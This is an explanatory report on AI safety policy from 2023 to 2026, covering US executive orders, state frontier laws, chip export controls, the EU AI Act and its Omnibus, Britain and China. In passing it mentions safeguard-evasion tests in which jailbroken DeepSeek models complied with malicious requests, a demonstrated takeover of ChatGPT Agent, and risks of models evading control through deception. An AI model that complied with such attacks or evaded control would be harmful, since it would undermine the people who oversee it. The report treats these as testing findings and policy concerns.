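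Three of CAISI's tasks have more to do with rivalry: comparing American models with those of adversaries, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The last is awkward for a testing body because, if CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, its staff might have to argue against a foreign government that wanted to act on it.

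CAISI's published work fits this mixed remit. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model and helps American companies sell theirs. CAISI also found a flaw in an American product in 2025, when its staff showed how an attacker could take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed the problem within a day.

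Much less public information is available about CAISI's staff and 2026 budget than about those of its British counterpart, so it is hard to tell how much testing CAISI can do now or whether it has enough people to carry out its remit.

### The network lost its name too

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their staff ran the same tests on the same models to learn why results differ between laboratories. In 2025 they extended this work to AI agents, testing in several languages whether agents leaked sensitive data or helped with fraud and cyber-attacks.

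In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States remained a member. The new name describes the network's joint exercises fairly accurately but no longer mentions safety, which is the purpose of the measurements. China is not a member. It announced its own counterpart to the safety institutes at the time of the Paris summit, though CSIS notes that this body works differently from the British and American ones.

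### Was it a retreat?

Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, describes the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit's statement.

Others thought the change was overdue. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it for rejecting precautionary regulation that would hold back entrepreneurs. Some safety advocates were fairly unconcerned about CAISI. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported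 that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for safeguards, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

"Retreat" seems the better word for the summits, because governments dropped work they had begun. At Seoul they set a deadline for companies and a goal for themselves. In Paris they did not publicly assess the quality of the companies' frameworks, and they let their own goal lapse. They didn't return to either in New Delhi.

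Defenders of the newer summits make a good case for their choice of participants and topics. A government in Kenya or Bangladesh may reasonably care more about affordable computing power than about which company crosses a threshold first, and the Bletchley summit offered such governments little. But the newer promises on access and jobs were no firmer than the earlier ones on safety. Countries that wanted cheaper access to AI got a voluntary charter that didn't guarantee them a share of chips.

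The case that safety work narrowed rather than ended is much stronger for the institutes than for the meetings. It is strongest in Britain, where the institute gained money and kept testing for loss of control. The narrowing went further in the United States. CAISI's published tasks don't mention models escaping their developers' control, and the emphasis on "demonstrable" risks favours dangers that officials already know how to test for. Nobody has told CAISI to study loss of control, though it still could under its general duty to assess capabilities.

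The narrower focus had a drawback that tends to be overlooked in arguments about catastrophic risk. In 2023 critics had complained that governments neglected people whom AI was already harming. By 2025 both institutes had moved further away from bias, and the summits had taken up jobs and access instead. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" about the British change. Kyle answered that other programmes would deal with bias. He may be right about who should do the work, but those programmes don't have the institute's early access to frontier models, so they are less likely to find a problem before release.

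Safety work may have gained something from moving off the summits' main agenda. At the Paris side events, researchers discussed loss of control at length, and the institutes' testers have kept cooperating while their governments disagreed about much else. But testers can't order a company to delay a model, as governments can. Between the Seoul summit and Britain's proposal for a "Manchester Compact" in November 2026, governments had little occasion at the summits to discuss when they should order a delay.

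## How did the United States change its AI policy?

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so US law can bind them, unlike summit declarations. President Biden first imposed binding requirements on developers of frontier models by executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. States then set their own requirements, and the White House tried to stop them.

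### Biden's order and its legal basis

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from companies to check that American industry can support national defence. In Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told the Commerce Department to use that power on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by escaping human control through deception. The definition covered such models even if their developers had added safeguards.

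Nobody can tell how dangerous a model is before testing it, so Biden used the amount of computation in its training as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department chose a better criterion, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report their location and computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

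Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order gave officials no power to block a release.

Very few models could have met the threshold while the order was in force, since even the largest training runs probably didn't pass it until 2025. But companies also had to report planned training runs, so officials could learn about a very large model before it was trained.

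The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Every quarter, companies would report qualifying work planned for the next six months, then answer any follow-up questions within 30 days. The department justified the proposal partly on grounds of competitiveness. The Defense Production Act links the international competitiveness of American industry to national defence, and the department argued that military suppliers would need safe and reliable AI models to keep up with foreign rivals. It seems the department never issued a final rule.

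The reporting duty was a small part of a long order that also covered civil rights, workers, privacy and visas for AI specialists. In October 2024 the White House said agencies had completed more than a hundred actions, all on schedule, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024). Researchers at Stanford counted 150 separate requirements in the order. Of the 69 that the White House said it had met within the first 180 days, they could confirm only 49 from public information, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Agencies may still have met the other 20, since they don't publish everything they do.

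Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that it wouldn't make sense for the next president to discard this work. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies could still use the existing reports and guidance. The duty to keep reporting was much easier to remove because it had only ever rested on an order and an unfinished rule.

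### Order 14179 and the Action Plan

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of national policy. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) required advisers to review everything done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind only what conflicted with the new aim. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the replacements were meant to speed up both use and purchasing.

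Trump also asked for a plan within 180 days, and the administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts over 100 policy directives to federal agencies in the plan. The plan is nonbinding, as McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* points out, so it added no duties for developers by itself.

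The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended asking businesses which federal rules hold AI back, then revising or repealing those rules. It also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, review investigations begun under Biden and try to undo past settlements that burdened AI. Agencies would consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund projects there, but the administration said the federal government shouldn't interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

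Other recommendations would fit easily into a safety programme:

- **Evaluation:** CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, would test frontier models for national security risks together with their developers. Agencies would also build secure places to try out AI systems and recruit leading researchers.
- **Interpretability and control:** The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would start a programme on understanding models, controlling them and making them harder to attack.
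- **Biosecurity:** Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the orders and the customers.
- **Incidents:** Officials would add AI failures to the government's existing plans for responding to cyber-attacks.

On biosecurity, the Trump administration proposed to go further than Biden had. Both tied research funding to screened suppliers, but Biden's order suggested that a supplier could attest that it followed the rules, while Trump's Action Plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for a legal research institute, listed the section on national security evaluations first, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

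Trump issued three executive orders with the plan. They required agencies to buy only language models that were accurate and ideologically neutral, sped up the building of data centres, and set up a programme to export American AI. None covered evaluation, biosecurity or interpretability, which the administration apparently considered worthwhile but less urgent.

### SB 1047 and the moratorium

State legislators had started work on frontier safety before Trump returned to office. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage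 from a cyber-attack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether people used a model in risky settings. DeepSeek-V3 supported the first objection three months later, when it outscored GPT-4 with far less training compute. But the veto left California developers with no legal duty to hold back a dangerous model.

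Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have opposed it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills, which exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget.

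Seventeen Republican governors objected to the proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a new law against AI copies of musicians' voices, agreed to a five-year version and then backed out. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

The vote margin overstates opposition to the ban, because Cruz and others who had supported it voted to remove it once it was sure to fail. The vote still shows that the states had powerful defenders in both parties. Supporters tried and failed to revive the ban in the annual defence bill that autumn.

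### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), without going through Congress. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so it told federal agencies to act against state AI laws in three other ways.

The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws. The Federal Communications Commission would consider using its existing powers to set a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its existing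 ban on deception overrides them.

Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Under the FTC's theory, this ban should override any state law that makes a developer change a model's truthful answers to avoid unequal results for different groups, because the developer would have to deceive its users to comply. The administration's example was a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The theory is weak even for that law, because a model that ranks job applicants is making a prediction, and changing the ranking is not obviously a lie. The theory hardly applies to safety laws that require a company to publish its plans, because those laws don't require changes to the model's answers.

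On 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a draft statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the Colorado law, but Colorado replaced it on 14 May, before any court ruled. The new version mainly requires notices, and EPIC complained that it dropped important testing and safety duties.

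The administration can claim some success in Colorado, though Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it. By late November 2026, no court had ruled in the lawsuits or on the FTC's theory.

The White House also returned to Congress in March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

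The pair's bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. But those three duties are the core of the new state safety laws. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves that version's chances there.

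### What California and New York require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

Hochul had already agreed with legislators to rewrite the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for repeat offences, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendments removed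 the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which SB 1047 would also have imposed.

| | Order 14110 (federal) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Any company developing such a model | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
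| What they must disclose | Training plans, security and test results, to the government | A safety framework and reports on new models, to the public | Much the same, plus registration with the state |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| In force in early December 2026 | No, revoked 20 January 2025 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 |

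A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must follow that framework. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The risk must come from causes such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyber-attack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. California also protects employees who report these risks and requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries matter because the strongest models are often unreleased.

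The incident rules have gaps. In New York, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration website for developers on 10 November 2026, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit a week later, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

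The compute threshold is a larger problem. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which suggests that the duties for individual models may not apply to some of the best ones. Anthropic can still choose to publish reports on them, but a law that leaves this to the company is weaker than it looks. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53 as well.

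### Chips

Biden was already pursuing competitiveness through export controls before ChatGPT was released. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls were meant to slow China's military and technological progress and did not address the safety of American models.

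The Commerce Department's first rule restricted exports of a chip to China only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The American chipmaker Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed about as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. A year after the first rule, the department dropped the connection test so that the restrictions covered the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

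In its last days, the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most countries, with exceptions for close allies, and the first export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order had told officials to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on rented chips, since a Chinese firm could otherwise get the computing power without importing chips.

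Trump first tightened export controls on AI chips and then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 to China, which stopped sales. In May it cancelled Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports two days before companies had to comply. By August it was allowing H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated computing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules for approving sales case by case, though Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

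Selling H200s to China probably helps Nvidia more than it helps American AI developers. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese firms that depend on American chips will be slower to build an industry around Chinese ones, and that the revenue pays for American research. This is a serious argument about competitiveness, but it fits badly with the Action Plan, which called for stricter enforcement and described denying adversaries advanced computing as a matter of national security. Computing power is also a much clearer American advantage over China than a few months' lead in models, and the clearest one overall.

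### One national rule, or none?

The administration's strongest case against state laws starts with the fact that developers sell the same model in every state. The strictest large state can therefore in effect set the rule for all of them, although most Americans can't vote there. Fifty different sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups, which can't afford lawyers to handle them all. And if Chinese developers are only three or four months behind, even a short delay could use up much of the American lead.

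The administration also has evidence that early AI laws can be bad. Colorado replaced its law before it took full effect, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act within months. Legislators in California and New York chose a compute threshold that more efficient training has already undermined.

Critics reply that the administration has put more effort into removing state rules than into agreeing on a national one. The 2025 moratorium would have lasted almost four times as long as ChatGPT had then existed, with no federal safety standard to replace the state rules. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Critics can also cite Colorado and New York, which both corrected their laws quickly, something Congress seldom does. The frontier laws exempt small companies from the heaviest duties and mostly require large developers to do what many had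 already promised at Seoul.

The administration's argument about conflicting rules is fairly strong against laws like Colorado's original AI law, which reached many ordinary businesses that use AI. It is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their full duties fall on a handful of very large companies and the two states have deliberately made their rules similar. A single federal standard would be better than several state ones if it were at least as protective. Until Congress passes one, blocking these laws would leave developers with fewer duties.

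### Which duties went, and which came

Developers no longer have to report large training runs and safety tests to the federal government, and owners of large computing clusters no longer have to report their clusters. CAISI still tests models, but only with the developers' agreement. Companies that sell language models to federal agencies must now show that the models are ideologically neutral. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Neither the neutrality requirement nor the Take It Down Act deals with catastrophic risk, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December 2026.

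All the new safety duties are in state law. California's are in force, and New York's and Illinois's are due to take effect in 2027. They are stronger in some ways than the federal duty they followed, because legislators passed them, so no governor can revoke them alone, and because the public can read the frameworks. But a state office is less able than the federal government to judge secret tests of whether a model could help build a weapon, and a court or Congress could override the state laws. Neither Biden's order nor the laws that followed it gave any official the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

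## Did Europe, Britain and Asia follow the same course?

On 2 August 2026, EU officials gained the power under the AI Act to make a company take a dangerous model off the market. American laws on frontier models give nobody this power. Six days earlier, another EU law had come into force that postponed much of the rest of the Act, partly to make European companies more competitive. By then, governments in Britain, China, Japan and South Korea were promoting AI just as eagerly, but their requirements for developers differed widely.

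### The EU AI Act's four tiers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and sorted AI systems mainly by use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes four tiers. The act bans a few practices outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways or unfairly scoring their behaviour. It allows high-risk systems on strict conditions. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if people use it for a sensitive purpose such as hiring, lending or policing. For chatbots and image generators, the main duty is to ensure users can find out that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, carries almost no duties.

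For example, before a company can sell software that ranks job applicants, it will have to assess the software's risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy.

This scheme had no obvious place for ChatGPT, which can both rank applicants and write poems. Parliament and the member states therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, although France and others had wanted to leave these models to self-regulation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document how they built their models, give other companies the information they need to build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Providers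 of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, even if the models are open-source. These models are about as capable as the most advanced ones, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. It must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including with deliberate attacks.

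The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in California and New York. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 would be above the European threshold but below the American ones. DeepSeek-V3 is below even the European threshold, although it outscored GPT-4, which is above it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

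A larger gap concerns models that companies do not release. The duties apply only to models placed on the EU market. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to others, but a model used only for research would probably not be covered. California at least requires summaries of the risks from internal use.

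### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Independent experts drafted *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, to show developers how to comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

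Under that chapter, officials can check much of what companies promised at Seoul. Signatories still set their own risk levels, but they must now justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and report their test results to it. They have to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if no one is hurt, which makes the code stricter on this point than New York's law.

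Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The Commission's page now names 21, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either.

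A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the act and prove it in some other way. Signing has limited legal value, because only "harmonised standards", technical rules that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of compliance. The Parliament's researchers note that by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models.

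### Who enforces the act?

For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. Officials don't plan to start with these powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a Commission publication, calls technical talks with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says that in this respect "nothing changes in August".

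On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

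Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the new powers made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. That is probably right on paper, but the European Commission's AI Office is short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff but no power to order anything. Europe would have a much stronger system if one body had both the institute's level of technical staffing and the AI Office's powers.

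National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and many governments have been slow to set up these authorities. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name a contact point for the act. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who theirs was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), which cites the Parliament's think tank.

### What Brussels withdrew, funded and postponed

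The Commission gave up one planned safeguard altogether, the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Victims often can't prove what went wrong inside a system, so the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. On 11 February 2025, the day JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

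The proposal had been stuck for some time and many member states disliked it, though the timing looked like a concession to Washington. The EU had also updated its general law on defective products, which now covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. That law covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination, so it helps someone injured by a faulty medical system but not someone refused a loan by a biased one.

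In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which was mostly about building computing infrastructure. The Commission planned at least 13 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres open to researchers and start-ups, and up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also asked businesses where uncertainty about the AI Act was holding them back.

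The Commission used their answers in drafting the Digital Omnibus, which it proposed on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others, and half of this one dealt with the AI Act. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they were not. It also proposed that companies no longer be required to ensure their staff understood AI, and that governments encourage this instead.

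Parliament and the member states changed much of this before they agreed. Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, where the member states' governments vote, approved it on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties, which no longer depend on the standards. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

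| Duty | Original start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | February 2025 | Kept, with two more from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025 | Kept; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Kept |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | August 2026 | Kept for new systems; delayed to 2 December 2026 for older ones |
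| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Delayed to 2 August 2028; machinery moved to its own law |
| Ensuring that staff understand AI | February 2025 | Weakened |
| Easier lawsuits (AI Liability Directive) | Never law | Dropped |

The new bans cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system to make such material, or if its system can foreseeably be made to produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers added the bans, which the Commission had not proposed, to a bill that was meant to lighten the rules.

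Parliament and the Council also expanded the AI Office's role. It now supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including policing and border control (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

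### Was the delay only a delay?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU overregulates AI and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy Brussels time. More than 120 civil society groups instead called the whole Omnibus package, which also covered data protection, the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

There was a practical case for waiting. The Commission had asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Without standards, a small company would have had to work out alone how accurate its system had to be and how well people had to supervise it. Large companies can pay lawyers to do that, so applying the rules on time might have hurt the small firms that competitiveness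 policy is supposed to help.

But the delay will have lasting effects, so Raposo's term "cosmetic" is too weak. The high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker significantly changes the design. Selling one unit exempts the whole model, so a company could sell a single copy of its hiring software in November 2027 and go on selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but systems for private employers and banks have no such deadline. The postponement gives companies sixteen more months to put exempt systems on the market.

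How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their products. AI software changes quickly, so many exemptions may not last long. But a lender with a simple scoring model that works well enough would have little reason to redesign it.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has relied on existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the safety institute more independence.

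Ministers then delayed the bill twice. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had put it off until at least the summer, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June they delayed it for at least another year, in favour of a broader bill that might also settle a bitter dispute between technology companies and artists over the use of copyrighted work in training. By early December 2026 they had introduced neither version. The narrow bill would have been fairly easy to write, because most of the companies had already agreed to its main terms, but adding copyright tied it to that dispute.

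The government moved much faster on growth. On 13 January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan and said it would take forward all 50 recommendations. Matt Clifford, the Bletchley organiser who wrote the plan, recommended increasing public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, creating "AI growth zones" where data centres could get planning permission and electricity sooner, and opening more public data to researchers. He also recommended continued support for the safety institute, but he wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped AI-driven innovation.

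The British government's funding was less consistent than its language. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced but not funded. In June 2025 it promised £2 billion for the action plan and revived one of the shelved projects, a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

Parliament did pass narrower laws. In 2025 it criminalised creating sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent, fulfilling another manifesto promise. But developers of frontier models still have no AI-specific safety duties in Britain.

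### Did China relax its rules to compete?

China was regulating generative AI before the Bletchley summit. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules in April 2023. Regulators softened them considerably before the final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which is impossible with text from the internet. The final rules require them to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy. Regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that produced forbidden content, and replaced the draft's specific fines with penalties in existing laws. Most importantly, the final rules exempt companies and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

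Providers of generative AI services offered to the public must still prevent content that threatens state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what an assessment involves. The provider checks samples of its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with threats to the political system and including discrimination, commercial violations and other harms. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of those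 it should. The last requirement is meant to stop companies from making a model safe by having it refuse too many legitimate questions. China turned the document into a national standard in 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to register a service has good reason to follow it.

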